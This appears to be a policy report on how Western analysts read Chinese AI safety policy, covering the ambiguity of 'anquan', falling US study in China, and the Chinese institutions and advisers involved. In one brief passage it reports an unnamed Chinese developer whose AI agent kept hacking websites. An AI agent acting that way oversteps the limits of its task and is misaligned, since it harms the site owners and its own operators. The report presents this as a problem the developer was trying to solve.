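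Colville is right about priorities, and CAICT partly agrees with him. According to Concordia's summary of the November report, CAICT observed that foreign tests emphasize frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese tests concentrate on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values. The companies that signed may still have had more than political control in mind, because *anquan* covers both kinds of concern. Signing an *anquan* pledge therefore doesn't show which one a company cares about, and what the company tests for is better evidence.

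The same ambiguity causes problems when translating from English into Chinese. Britain's renaming of its AI Safety Institute as the AI Security Institute in 2025 signalled a shift in emphasis, but both names would normally have the same Chinese translation. CAICT avoided the problem by leaving the new name in English in a Chinese sentence.

Ding's solution is to write "safety/security" every time. This is clumsy, but it stops readers from assuming that the Chinese writer chose between the two. To tell which sense applies in a given sentence, readers need to look at the examples the writer lists under the word. Official English often uses both words too. For example, the English version of the companies' pledge calls its subject "AI safety and security".

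### What machines can and cannot do

Taibo's *China Academy of Information and Communications Technology releases Research Report* (2026), an English notice of the January report, appears to be a machine translation, and the Chinese original is available for comparison. The notice correctly names the publisher and reports that the industry faces challenges in technology, applications, management and collaborative governance. Someone sorting through a hundred such notices could tell that this one was about AI and worth a closer look.

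The details are worse. *Anquan* is translated as "security" in the title and "safety" in the text, and nothing tells the reader that the Chinese word is the same. One of the challenges is translated as "the expansion of endogenous safety exposure through technological development". The Chinese phrase (内生安全新敞口) means roughly that better technology creates new weaknesses inside the models. Each word of the English has some basis in the Chinese, but few readers would work out the meaning.

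A current language model would probably produce smoother English, especially if told to mark every use of *anquan*, but smooth English can make errors harder to spot. Readers of the Taibo notice can tell that something has gone wrong, but they would have no reason to suspect a fluent paragraph that translated *anquan* as "safety" without comment. A high average score on a general translation test would be only limited reassurance, because policy analysis often depends on a few words. A system that mistranslated those words could mislead readers even if it translated the other 99% of the document perfectly.

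The Lowy Institute article accepts that analysts need AI to sort through the material. Xinhua, the state news agency, averages about 15,000 articles a day in 11 languages, and the Chinese foreign ministry briefed the press 230 times in 2024. No team of people could keep up with that and everything else. But the article argues that AI cannot replace the Mandarin speakers who check what it finds. If analysts who don't read Chinese all use the same tools, they will see the same summaries and miss the same things.

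Its main example is the diplomatic phrase usually translated as "both sides should meet each other halfway". Read literally, it means that both countries should compromise. According to the article, China used it during the 2020–22 diplomatic freeze with Australia to blame Australia and demand that it change course. The article reports no test of whether an AI system would miss this meaning, and a model given the phrase's history might well explain it. But someone would have to know enough to ask, so the case for keeping human readers is fairly strong even if the software keeps improving. The article gives less guidance on how many readers an organization needs. An AI risk institute has much less to read than an intelligence agency, so a few good readers who check the important passages might be enough.

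Both human and machine translation require access to the source text. In 2023 CNKI, China's main database of academic papers, suspended many foreign institutions' access to some of its collections, including dissertations, conference papers and statistical yearbooks. The Wall Street Journal reported that year that American think-tank research based on open Chinese sources, including work by CSET, had helped prompt Beijing to restrict foreign access to data. Some of that access may have changed since.

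Restrictions like these matter more for the arguments that come before a policy than for the finished policy, because regulators want companies to read their rules and CAICT posts its reports on a public website. Concordia's issue 24, for example, describes a journal essay by Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, who wants the central government to have the power to suspend development of extremely dangerous AI. If foreigners lose access to journals and conference papers, they may hear of such proposals only when someone in China chooses to tell them.

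### What Beijing meant in September 2026

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling for the AI industry to slow down. He argued that a global slowdown would require cooperation with China but that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger, and he asked Washington to keep its restrictions on chip sales. Several speakers responded for China within two days, and Western readers disagreed about what the response meant.

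Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026) quotes foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun as saying on 14 September that fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition served no one's interest, and that all parties should promote open and inclusive development. Xinhua presented this as a reply to Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, who had all called for a slowdown. The Associated Press presented it mainly as a reply to the call to curb China's capabilities, in a report that WYSO published as *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) and The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026) are versions of the same report, so all three articles give readers the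 same interpretation.

Forbes BiH, the Bosnian edition of Forbes, reported that Guo had not directly commented on the proposals to slow down, but it headlined the article *Kina odbacuje pozive na usporavanje razvoja AI-ja* ("China rejects calls to slow AI development").

Other headlines attributed statements to the wrong speaker. Global Times, a state-run newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook", but *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) attributes a version of the phrase to Beijing. *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala) refers to leaders in its headline but to AI experts in its description. A state newspaper's editorial is some evidence of what officials think, but they can disown it more easily than they can disown their ministry's spokesperson.

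Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, also published an essay that weekend. According to The Korea Times, he warned that hostile forces could use AI to undermine political institutions and ideology, and to endanger critical information infrastructure. A senior official was taking AI risk seriously, though the risks he listed fall mostly on the political side of *anquan*.

Analysts drew different conclusions. The Trivium China Podcast, from a firm that advises businesses on Chinese policy, introduced its discussion by saying that Washington and Beijing had both said no. Kendra Schaefer, the firm's head of technology policy research, thinks China takes AI risk seriously but will not accept that its own progress is the problem. She argues that those who found Beijing's response dismissive had overlooked how much AI regulation it was already planning. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy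 Institute thought an obvious question for Beijing was what cooperation on safety would look like while the US restricts China's access to advanced computing.

The most hopeful reading comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a catastrophic-risk organization that wants governments to coordinate on AI. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects Chinese statements, including Xi Jinping's 2026 call for measures to "forestall loss of control", as evidence that China wants to cooperate. A collection of promising statements can't show how common they are compared with discouraging ones. Xi could also want strong precautions at home without wanting Chinese companies to slow down.

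Schaefer's interpretation fits the evidence best because it explains both the hostile replies and the warnings about AI risk without assuming that Guo answered a question he avoided. It may still be wrong about what China would accept in private, perhaps in exchange for access to chips. A more accurate translation of Guo's remarks would not help much to settle this, because the published English versions differ only slightly. Settling it would require someone who could ask a Chinese official which part of the proposal Beijing objected to, and who had reason to believe the answer.

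## How Western analysts gain experience of China, and why fewer do since 2020

Western analysts who could question Chinese officials have usually spent a good deal of time in China. They normally take language classes at a Western university, study in China for a year or more, work there, and then take a post at home. Rosie Levine, who directs the US-China Education Trust (USCET), a Washington non-profit that promotes educational exchange, took this path. According to USCET's *America's China Talent Challenge* (2026), she lived in Beijing from 2014 to 2018, where she earned a master's degree at Peking University and worked for a heritage group, and then joined the National Committee on US–China Relations.

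Some people gain experience of China through work. Ker Gibbs, who teaches business at the University of San Francisco, told Pak (*Xi said China would welcome American students for exchanges. What's the reality?*, 2026) that an American consultancy sent him to Shanghai in the 1990s to help factories with management and inventory control. He went on to a 30-year career in China. Many others went as journalists or English teachers. Some senior people did their language training outside the mainland, including Dennis Wilder, who learned Mandarin in Hong Kong and later ran East Asian affairs at the White House.

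Analysts who spend time in China also make contacts there. Neysun Mahboubi, a scholar of Chinese law at the University of Pennsylvania, told Pak that his regular visits since 1995 had let him meet major figures in his field early in his career. He finds the research environment more constrained today, though not closed.

### Fewer students, classes and jobs

The best figures come from Open Doors, an annual survey that the US government funds and the Institute of International Education (IIE) runs. It counts Americans who earn credit at their home universities for studying abroad. Open Doors' *Country and Area Facts and Figures 2025* (2026) covers mainland China, and a companion sheet (Open Doors, 2026) covers Hong Kong.

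| Academic year | Americans in mainland China | Americans in Hong Kong |
|---|---|---|
| 2017/18 | 11,613 | 1,859 |
| 2018/19 | 11,639 | 2,314 |
| 2019/20 | 2,481 | 543 |
| 2020/21 | 382 | 32 |
| 2021/22 | 211 | 120 |
| 2022/23 | 469 | 259 |
| 2023/24 | 1,749 | 485 |

The number of Americans studying in mainland China in 2023/24 was 15% of the number five years earlier. In November 2026 Pak, citing IIE, put the number at just under 2,000, which may be the figure for 2024/25. The decline began before the pandemic, since nearly 15,000 Americans studied in China in 2011/12, according to People's Daily Online's *More US students expected to study in China*.

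The pandemic explains why the number of American students in China collapsed, but not why it has recovered so little, since American students have returned to other parts of East Asia. Almost 314,000 Americans studied abroad in 2024/25, with record numbers in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, according to IIE's *U.S. Colleges and Universities Host 1.1M International Students in 2025-2026 School Year* (2026).

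Open Doors misses some of the most relevant people because IIE doesn't track Americans who enroll at foreign universities for full degrees, according to the South China Morning Post's *Number of Americans studying in mainland China falls sharply*. The figures would include a six-week summer course for credit but not Levine's master's degree. The number of future analysts in China could therefore have fallen by more or less than the table suggests.

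Chinese study at American colleges was already declining before 2020. Enrollments fell by 13.1% between 2013 and 2016, from roughly 61,000 students to about 53,000. Asia Society's *21st Century Chinese* describes the drop as puzzling because most people had expected growth. Colleges had 105 fewer Chinese programs in 2021 than in 2016, according to Axios' *College students bid adieu to foreign language classes* (2023). German and French lost more programs, so the decline was partly a move away from foreign languages in general.

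The US government has withdrawn much of its funding for Americans to study or work in China. It ended the Fulbright exchanges with China and Hong Kong in 2020. The Peace Corps, which had sent volunteers to teach English in inland provinces since 1993, left the same year. USCET lists both among the programs that remain suspended or closed for China, along with the Boren fellowships and the Critical Language Scholarship. 80,000 Hours' career review still cites the Boren program's preference for China as a sign that the US government values time there. Kevin Chen's *China opens door to 100,000 American students* reports that in late 2025 the government also halted Title VI funding, which supports language and area studies at American universities, including for students who never go abroad.

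Jobs in China have also become scarcer. In March 2020 Beijing expelled American reporters working for the New York Times, the Wall Street Journal and the Washington Post, after Washington capped the number of Chinese state media staff in the United States. Gibbs tells students who ask about a career in China that he no longer sees the openings he had, because a mature economy needs less foreign expertise and Beijing now puts security first.

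Levine told The PIE News that many students avoid China for fear of losing a future security clearance. Others never consider going. Josh Lipman, a public policy student in Washington, told The Straits Times in *Should young Americans study in China?* that China "just isn't really on people's radar". He had some worries about surveillance, but they would not necessarily have stopped him. Restoring a scholarship would do little for a student like him, though it would help those who want to go but can't afford it.

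### Australia and Europe

Australia's shortage of China expertise is older than the pandemic. In 2015 fewer than 400 students without a Chinese family background took Chinese in their last year of school, according to the Lowy Institute. The government has spent more than A$40.6 million to address the shortage since 2023, and in May it conceded that a sustained decline in the study of Asian languages had weakened the country. One candidate, writing for the Lowy Institute, described traveling from Canberra to Sydney for a Chinese exam and being the only person taking it in the room.

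For Europe there is only a rough total. China had 380,000 foreign students in 2024/25, of whom 15.6%, or about 59,000, came from Europe, according to *China attracts 380,000 intl students as its global education appeal grows* (Zou, 2026), a state media report based on education ministry figures. The ministry counts degree students, so the figure isn't comparable with Open Doors, and "Europe" presumably includes Russia. The figure also doesn't show how many students came from Britain, or how many study Chinese politics rather than medicine or engineering. The total from all countries was about 492,000 in 2018, so the percentage fall was far smaller than for Americans.

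### When the missing students will be missed

Someone who was 20 in 2020 and couldn't go to China would have been ready for a first job as an analyst around 2025, so employers should already be noticing a shortage of junior analysts with experience in China. If mid-career means ages 35 to 45, the gap will reach mid-career analysts between 2035 and 2045. USCET forecasts a critical shortage of experts with experience in China "within a decade" as today's specialists retire, which fits this timing.

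How bad the shortage gets depends on how many analysts the United States needs. Schneider and Prasad estimate that there are 700 China researchers outside the US government, which gives a rough idea of the number. If a career lasts 35 years, maintaining that number takes about 20 recruits a year. That is one in every 580 Americans who studied in China in 2018/19, or one in 87 of the 1,749 who did in 2023/24, which still seems possible. In the three worst years, when an average of 354 Americans studied there, it would have been one in 18.

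So the loss is probably severe for a few age groups and milder for later ones, at least for research outside government. This could be too hopeful, because government agencies need China specialists too, and they aren't in the 700. USCET also reports that most of the Americans now in China are on short undergraduate programs and that very few are postgraduates, who are more likely to become specialists. On the other hand, some people who missed their year in 2020 will have gone later, and others learned Chinese in Taiwan, which hosted 468 American students in 2021/22, more than twice as many as the mainland.

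USCET has an interest in the forecast. It exists to promote exchange, the US Embassy in Beijing paid for the report, and many of the more than 50 organizations it consulted run programs in China. But it also consulted the FBI and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which don't depend on enrollment in those programs.

### What runs the other way

The Chinese government says it wants more Americans to visit. In 2023 Xi Jinping set a target of 50,000 young American visitors in five years, and China had reached it by May 2026, according to Xinhua's *Over 50,000 U.S. youth visit China for exchanges, study since 2023* (2026). In September 2026 he invited another 100,000 over the next five years. But the 50,000 include people who came for summer camps and sports competitions, and fewer than 2,000 Americans a year study in China for credit. USCET describes most of the subsidized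 trips as introductory visits of one to three weeks and expects them to have no direct effect on the supply of experts in the short or medium term.

Visiting has become easier in other ways. Since December 2023 China has let citizens of France, Germany and a growing number of other countries stay without a visa for a few weeks, which is long enough for a conference or a round of interviews. The K visa, which began in October 2025, allows longer stays and gives foreign scientists and engineers more flexibility to work in China. It would suit a technical AI safety researcher better than a policy analyst.

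Two master's programs come closer to replacing the old path. Schwarzman Scholars at Tsinghua University and the Yenching Academy at Peking University, where Levine studied, bring graduates from many countries to Beijing for a year or more. Each admits on the order of a hundred students a year, so even a few who went into AI policy would noticeably enlarge a field with about 40 identifiable specialists. But both programs teach largely in English, so a graduate may still be unable to read a draft standard in Chinese.

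Chinese people abroad are by far the largest pool of people who know China. According to IIE, American universities had 254,458 students from China in 2025/26, and 61,545 of them were on Optional Practical Training, which lets foreign graduates work in the United States for up to three years. They already read Chinese, and many study computer science. A risk institute that needed someone to read Chinese could probably find one of them faster than it could train an American.

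The AI risk field may be freer than governments to hire people with ties to China. The Lowy Institute notes that Australians with family in China or Taiwan struggle to get security jobs, because vetting treats continuing foreign ties as a risk. Most catastrophic-risk organizations don't require security clearances, and 80,000 Hours thinks a mix of nationalities is often an advantage in work on coordination between China and the West.

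The supply of Chinese students in the US is shrinking too, though from a much higher level. The US issued 40,034 student visas to Chinese citizens between May and August 2025, 34% fewer than in the same months of 2024, according to the Chinese business outlet Caixin. The US government has also proposed fees of up to $100,000 for each foreign student whom a college recommends for Optional Practical Training, according to Higher Ed Dive's *International student enrollment fell 2.7% in 2025-26*. If that rule takes effect, a Chinese graduate whom a small non-profit wants to hire may not have permission to work.

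### Whether living in China makes analysis better

Most people who have lived in China think the experience improved their understanding of the country. Gregory Kulacki, then an analyst of Chinese nuclear policy at the Union of Concerned Scientists, described his first year there as "a year of unlearning" because what he saw did not support what he had studied (Kulacki 2015, *China in Focus #18*). Chen gives the example of Derk Bodde, the first Fulbright scholar, who was in Beijing in 1948 and 1949. Bodde recorded ordinary people's excitement at the end of Nationalist rule, along with their criticisms of the new rulers. Some outsiders assumed that the revolution was an extension of Soviet influence, or that the Communists had forced it on an unwilling population.

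Advocates of exchange naturally choose cases like these, which turned out well. But in his own post, Kulacki complained about confident American experts, among them David Shambaugh of George Washington University, who argued in 2015 that the endgame of Communist Party rule had begun. Both men had decades of first-hand experience of China, but it evidently didn't lead them to the same conclusion.

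Nobody seems to have compared the track records of China analysts who have lived there with those of analysts who haven't. The nearest evidence is on expertise in general. Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) scored thousands of forecasts by political specialists and found that they were barely more accurate on their own subjects than on others. That is a reason for caution about the idea that a few years in Beijing help an analyst predict what the Politburo will do. But Tetlock did not test whether living in a country helps, and forecasting is only part of an analyst's job. An analyst who has worked in a Chinese company may be much better at explaining how companies will treat a new regulation, even if they are no better at predicting it.

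Living in China could also make analysis worse. A foreigner in Beijing or Shanghai mostly meets educated residents of rich cities, and may come to share their view of the country. Anyone who hopes to return has a reason to avoid subjects that could lead to a visa denial. The Chinese government also influences who gains experience of the country, and USCET reports that it denies some scholars visas because of what they study. If the people it admits are more sympathetic on average, or work on less sensitive subjects, a consensus among people with recent experience is weaker evidence than it seems. The short official tours may be the worst case, because guests can come home with strong impressions and no chance to correct them.

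Staying in Washington can also bias an analyst's view of China. For *Under Pressure* (2024), Cerny and Truex interviewed more than 50 American foreign policy professionals and surveyed nearly 500. They found a variety of opinion about China, but many participants complained of groupthink or "hawkflation", and about a quarter of those surveyed reported instances of professional pressure. An analyst who has worked only in Washington faces that pressure with no experience of China to weigh against it.

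A long stay probably does improve an analyst's work, especially on matters that documents don't cover, such as whether officials enforce a rule or whose advice they take. The evidence is mainly testimony, which doesn't show how large the benefit is. Organizations would be wise to have some staff who have lived in China and some who haven't, and to be suspicious if the two groups never disagree.

### What this means for the AI risk field

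Almost all of this evidence concerns China experts in general. Some of the AI risk field's specialists, including Kwan Yee Ng and Julia Chen, have lived in China, but nobody seems to have published figures on how many of them have, or on how that number has changed since 2020.

The fall in student numbers can't be the original cause of the field's shortage, because Todd and Tse described the shortage in 2018, when more than 11,000 Americans a year were still going to China to study. Specialists now in their thirties were students before the numbers fell. If few of them work on AI risk, the more likely reasons are that the field was small, had few jobs for them, or had employers who looked for people who already shared their outlook.

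Existing experience also goes out of date, which may be the more immediate problem. China's main rules on generative AI date from 2023, so an analyst who left Beijing in 2019 has never seen a company comply with them. Someone who already reads Chinese could catch up on much of this in a few months in China, if a suitable host would take them. Training a new analyst takes much longer. A student who starts Chinese in 2027 will probably not be ready for a first job until the early 2030s, and many people in the AI risk field expect the most important decisions about AI to come before then. If they are right, they should spend more on sending current staff to China and hiring Chinese graduates than on scholarships for undergraduates.

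## Where Chinese AI policy is made and where foreigners can reach it

No single Chinese body is in charge of AI risk, so anyone who goes to China to learn about AI policy has to choose whom to ask for a meeting. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI*, a briefing from mid-2026, describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both China and the United States. Most people who know how to test advanced models have no power to regulate them, and most agencies with that power lack people who can do the testing. In China, foreigners can meet many of the experts but few of the people who make the decisions.

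### The Party and the ministries

The table combines Asia Society's account of each body's powers with contacts from several sources. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) is the most useful of these. It reviews that year's World AI Conference (WAIC), which takes place in Shanghai each July.

| Body | What it decides | How foreigners have reached it, or could |
|---|---|---|
| Party leaders and their commissions | Overall priorities for AI, security and technology | Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, met one Politburo member in 2025 |
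| State Council (premier and vice premiers) | Economic planning, industry, science and trade talks | Government delegations and summits |
| CAC | Online content, algorithms, data security and the release of generative AI services | Indirectly, through technical bodies such as TC260 |
| Industry ministry | Industrial policy and technical standards | Its think tank, CAICT |
| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) | Planning, investment and computing infrastructure | One of its officials spoke at a WAIC session in 2025 |
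| Science ministry | Research funding and innovation policy | A vice minister met Hinton in 2025 |
| Foreign ministry | China's position in international talks | Diplomats, former diplomats and advisers at Tsinghua |
| Security ministries and the military | Cybercrime, intelligence and military uses | Rarely visible to foreigners |
| TC260 | Cybersecurity and AI safety standards | Individual experts who worked on its AI standards |

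Asia Society thinks some of the most important people may rarely meet foreign counterparts. One of them is Cai Qi, Xi Jinping's chief of staff and the fifth-ranked member of the Politburo Standing Committee, the small group at the top of the Party. Cai also sits on the Party commission above the CAC, so an AI warning from the CAC could reach Xi quickly. Senior officials who travel abroad aren't necessarily easier to talk to. Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit* reports that the delegation Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing led to Paris in February 2025 kept a low profile.

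Hinton's meetings are an exception, and few researchers have his standing. He, former Google chief Eric Schmidt and others met Chen Jining, the Party secretary of Shanghai and a Politburo member. Hinton later met Vice Minister of Science and Technology Long Teng. The official summaries don't mention which risks they discussed, but Concordia thinks Hinton probably raised loss of control, since he talked about it so much in public that week.

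Chinese scientists can get further than foreigners. In April 2025 the Politburo held a study session on AI, only its second on the subject, and Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, briefed the members. Three months later Zheng warned at WAIC that once AI systems ran their own training, they could develop beyond human prediction and control. Concordia had not known him to speak publicly about such risks before. It is unclear whether he gave the Politburo the same warning, but foreigners who want to get an idea to the top leaders would probably do better to persuade someone like Zheng than to seek a meeting themselves.

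The CAC matters most to companies, because they need its clearance to offer a generative AI service in China. Its head since 2018, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the Party's Propaganda Department, which helps explain why the CAC puts so much emphasis on political content in its rules. The foreign ministry is more used to foreign visitors, but it cannot give orders to the CAC, the NDRC or the industry ministry. It has little technical knowledge and relies on outside experts, especially at Tsinghua University. A Chinese diplomat may therefore pass a foreigner's technical argument to a professor whom the foreigner could have met directly.

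### Advisers and institutes

According to Singer and colleagues, policy ideas often reach Chinese officials mainly through academics. On AI risk, a few academics matter far more than the rest, and most of those few are at Tsinghua.

Xue Lan advises the State Council and chairs a national expert committee on AI governance. He is also dean of the Schwarzman Scholars program and of Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, which organizes an international forum. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, leads the Tsinghua center that holds the long-running dialogue with Brookings. Andrew Yao is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest honor in computer science, and received a public letter of praise from Xi in 2024. He is a main convener of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where many Western scientists have met him.

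Zeng Yi works at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and directs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. He has briefed the UN Security Council on AI and sits on a national AI governance committee. Foreign academics can also reach him through scientific conferences. In October 2025, for example, he and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge chaired a session in Beijing, according to ANSO (2025), an alliance of scientific organizations. They also launched a research network on AI development and governance there, according to Liu Chao Lab (2025).

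Zhou Bowen directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which builds its own models and runs OpenCompass, a widely used platform for testing models. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), Paul Triolo, a technology analyst at the Asia Society, judges the laboratory to be perhaps the most technically capable tester of advanced models in China. But he finds little public evidence that it can demand access to other companies' models before release, or that its results automatically affect a regulator's decision. The laboratory would also be testing its own competitors.

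Which institute to approach depends on the subject. IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, first published in October 2024, recommends CAICT for model evaluations, the Shanghai AI Laboratory for technical research and TC260 for standards. TC260 covers many technologies, so IAPS advises contacting the people there who have worked on AI safety. For international cooperation, it recommends Xue's institute and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI). BAAI has since become harder for Americans to work with because the US government put it on the Entity List, which restricts exports to listed organizations.

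These advisers' views are not typical of Chinese officials, so a visitor who met only Yao, Xue and Zeng could badly misjudge what the average official thinks. Singer and colleagues think they hold a minority position in Chinese AI policy, and foreigners meet them partly because the advisers already worry about catastrophic risks. At a 2024 conference in Shanghai, for example, Yao said of advanced AI that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated".

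### CnAISDA

CnAISDA grew out of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, where Britain and the United States announced the first government AI safety institutes. Drawing on dozens of interviews, Singer and colleagues found that these institutes made several leading Chinese experts want one for China. At a BAAI conference in June 2024, Chinese panelists welcomed the idea in response to comments from Max Tegmark, head of the Future of Life Institute. A month later the Party's leaders called for a system to supervise AI safety but didn't specify which risks it should cover. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then seem to have competed for the role.

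The result was a network, so the government did not have to choose a winner. Its founding members are Tsinghua, Peking University, BAAI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, the Institute of Automation (where Zeng works), CAICT, and the China Center for Information Industry Development, which is also under the industry ministry.

Sources point to two founding dates. Zeng used the name "China AI Development and Safety Research Network" on a slide at the United Nations in September 2024. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) mentions a website with the same Chinese name, which the Internet Archive first captured that month. But the website listed no people or member organizations, and several experts in Beijing noted in late October and early November that China had not yet announced its institute. *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on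 Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a notice from Xue's Institute for AI International Governance, dates the official launch to February 2025.

February 2025 is the better date for CnAISDA's launch. Its own website was online by 6 February, and the network held its first public event on 11 February, alongside the Paris AI Action Summit. The September website may have belonged to an earlier plan or a rival bid. Zeng's Beijing institute, which is not a member of CnAISDA, adds to the confusion because DigiChina dates its launch to September 2024 and Asia Society to February 2025.

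CnAISDA's main job is to represent China in talks with foreign safety institutes. It does not test models, though several of its members do, and it has no known power to make a company cooperate. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reported in October 2025 that CnAISDA lacked dedicated staff and its own budget. Britain's institute, by comparison, began with £50 million a year and has more than 100 full-time staff.

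It does have some official backing. The Institute for AI International Governance's *China AI Development and Safety Association Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025) claimed the Chinese government's support from the start. Huo Fupeng, who directs a center at the NDRC, confirmed this support at WAIC in July 2025, and Concordia believes he was the first official to do so publicly. Singer and colleagues had suggested a month earlier that the NDRC might be the sponsor. Huo's appearance is consistent with that suggestion but doesn't prove it.

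"Safety" comes before "development" in the usual English version of the name and after it in the Chinese. Singer and colleagues think this may be an attempt to please both audiences. But the Tsinghua institute's English report on the Paris launch put "development" first, so the organizers may not have settled on a translation.

CnAISDA is useful to foreign researchers mostly as a way to meet people. Its closed-door evening event at WAIC in July 2026 drew more than 70 participants, including members of delegations from Britain, the United States, Singapore and India, and science officials from foreign embassies. Yao named long-term loss of control as one of three main risks, along with misuse and "cognitive erosion". A visitor could have met much of China's AI safety community there, but it is unclear from the published account whether anyone from a Chinese ministry attended.

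### How loss of control entered official documents

The idea that humans could lose control of AI took several years to move from scientists to official Chinese documents. Some Chinese technical experts were already worried about this in the late 2010s. In 2019 Fu led work on principles that included keeping AI safe and controllable. In 2021 the science ministry published ethical norms that called for AI to remain under human control at all times. Xue chaired the advisory body that wrote the norms.

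In 2023 Chinese scientists signed two public statements with Western colleagues, one on the risk of extinction and one on uncontrolled AI development, and China signed the Bletchley Declaration. TC260 released an AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024. This is almost certainly the voluntary framework that IAPS describes as listing loss of human control among its risks. The official summary of the Politburo's April 2025 study session warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response.

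TC260 and CNCERT/CC, China's national cyber emergency team, published version 2.0 of the framework on 15 September 2025 under the guidance of the CAC. According to Asia Society, it covers cyberattacks, loss of control and weapons of mass destruction, and introduces a system for grading risks. Asia Society considers it the closest thing China has to an official list of risks from the most advanced AI.

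The order of events is compatible with foreign influence but doesn't establish it. Human control was in Chinese documents by 2021, two years before the joint statements. The people who might have carried the idea from foreign meetings to Chinese regulators, such as Xue, had held similar views for some time. No drafter seems to have explained publicly why version 2.0 includes loss of control. A Chinese regulator could have reached the idea without foreign help, since an uncontrollable technology is an obvious worry for a government that values control.

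Experts who get a concern into a draft may also be unable to keep it there as the text becomes more authoritative. An early draft of a TC260 technical document on generative AI mentioned long-term risks, including AI deception and biological weapons. When TC260 began turning the document into a national standard, which has more authority, the first draft of the standard didn't mention those risks.

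Other cases offer better evidence of foreign influence. CnAISDA's founders presented it as China's equivalent of foreign AI safety institutes. A CAICT report about its testing platform prominently cited Hinton's fear of AI taking over. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI companies promised to set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Singer and colleagues treat the pledge that 17 Chinese companies signed that December as a Chinese adaptation of the Seoul promises.

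The most direct testimony is in Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs*, which reports that an unnamed developer who trained AI agents at a Chinese company had drawn on METR's work. The developer's main problem was stopping the agent from hacking websites. METR publishes its work, so it could have influenced the company without knowing anyone there.

Analysts disagree about how much the idea matters to Chinese officials now. Alvin Wang Graylin, who attended WAIC in 2026, heard from people close to the regulators that "safety" still meant security and control of information. He expects proposals about loss of control to make little progress, and proposals about criminals or terrorists using AI to do better. Triolo, who attended the same conference, thought official attention to safety had changed a great deal. He called Xi's remarks on the subject groundbreaking, and reported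 a leading AI safety researcher's joke that they "could have been written by me".

Both can be right, since much of Triolo's account is about safety institutes and speeches, while Graylin was describing regulators and commercial laboratories. Graylin himself noticed more interest in loss of control at some of the safety institutes. Anyone who wants to discuss loss of control should probably approach those institutes first, and start with practical problems such as runaway agents when speaking to companies.

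### Conferences and international bodies

WAIC is probably the easiest place for a foreign researcher to meet many of these people in a few days. The premier opened it in 2024 and 2025, and Xi gave the keynote for the first time in 2026. The 2025 conference included over 100 smaller forums. Concordia counted 16 on AI safety and governance, including one it hosted. The count was 15 the year before, so the amount of safety discussion had barely changed, even though a main session now focused on it. Officials also hold a ministerial meeting at WAIC. Representatives of more than 30 countries and international organizations attended it in 2025.

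China used the 2026 conference to launch the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Premier Li Qiang had proposed a year earlier. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July. The members include Russia, Indonesia, Brazil and Pakistan, but no major Western democracy. KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes UN Secretary-General António Guterres as calling WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's earlier initiative on AI governance. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), which relays a Caixin report, describes it as a push to shape governance outside the UN system. Graylin thinks China intends it to compete with UN efforts, but that its actual program would fit well beside them.

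WAICO offers little to an AI risk researcher so far. Its members are governments, and its early promises are mostly to help developing countries, for example with 5,000 training places over five years. Graylin suggests that Western governments seek observer status and contribute to evaluation standards. If they did, their technical experts would have a new reason to meet Chinese ones. A UN-supported network of AI training centers, launched in Geneva in July 2026, has a similar focus. A center at Fudan University in Shanghai represents China in the network (Zong 2026, *Global Network of Centers for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity Building*).

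The International AI Safety Report suits researchers better because its contributors work on the science of AI risk. For the 2025 edition, Zeng sat on the expert advisory panel, Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua was a senior adviser, and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia was on the writing team. Working on a shared text gives people a reason to keep talking and shows where they disagree. But governments don't have to follow the report, and few researchers can contribute to it.

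Foreign governments can also have their own institutes work with Chinese ones. Singapore has worked with BAAI on testing AI systems for weaknesses, and Britain's institute has approached Chinese organizations. In mid-2026 Asia Society found that US officials had not yet engaged seriously with China's AI safety community.

### Two visits in 2026

Chinese AI companies are easier to visit than the CAC, but they are selective about visitors. In May 2026, a group of AI experts and writers from the United States and Britain spent nine days visiting companies including DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. Two months later, a delegation from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, traveled to Beijing, Hangzhou and Shanghai but could not get many of the company meetings it wanted.

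The May visitors could offer Chinese AI companies expertise and publicity. Lingua Sinica's writer, who was on the trip, describes engineers eager to exchange technical knowledge with experts in the group. Z.ai and Moonshot met the visitors over pizza or fried fish. An unnamed source told The Beijing News that the companies had more practical experience than the visiting scholars, but that the exchange was a good chance to spread the influence of Chinese models abroad.

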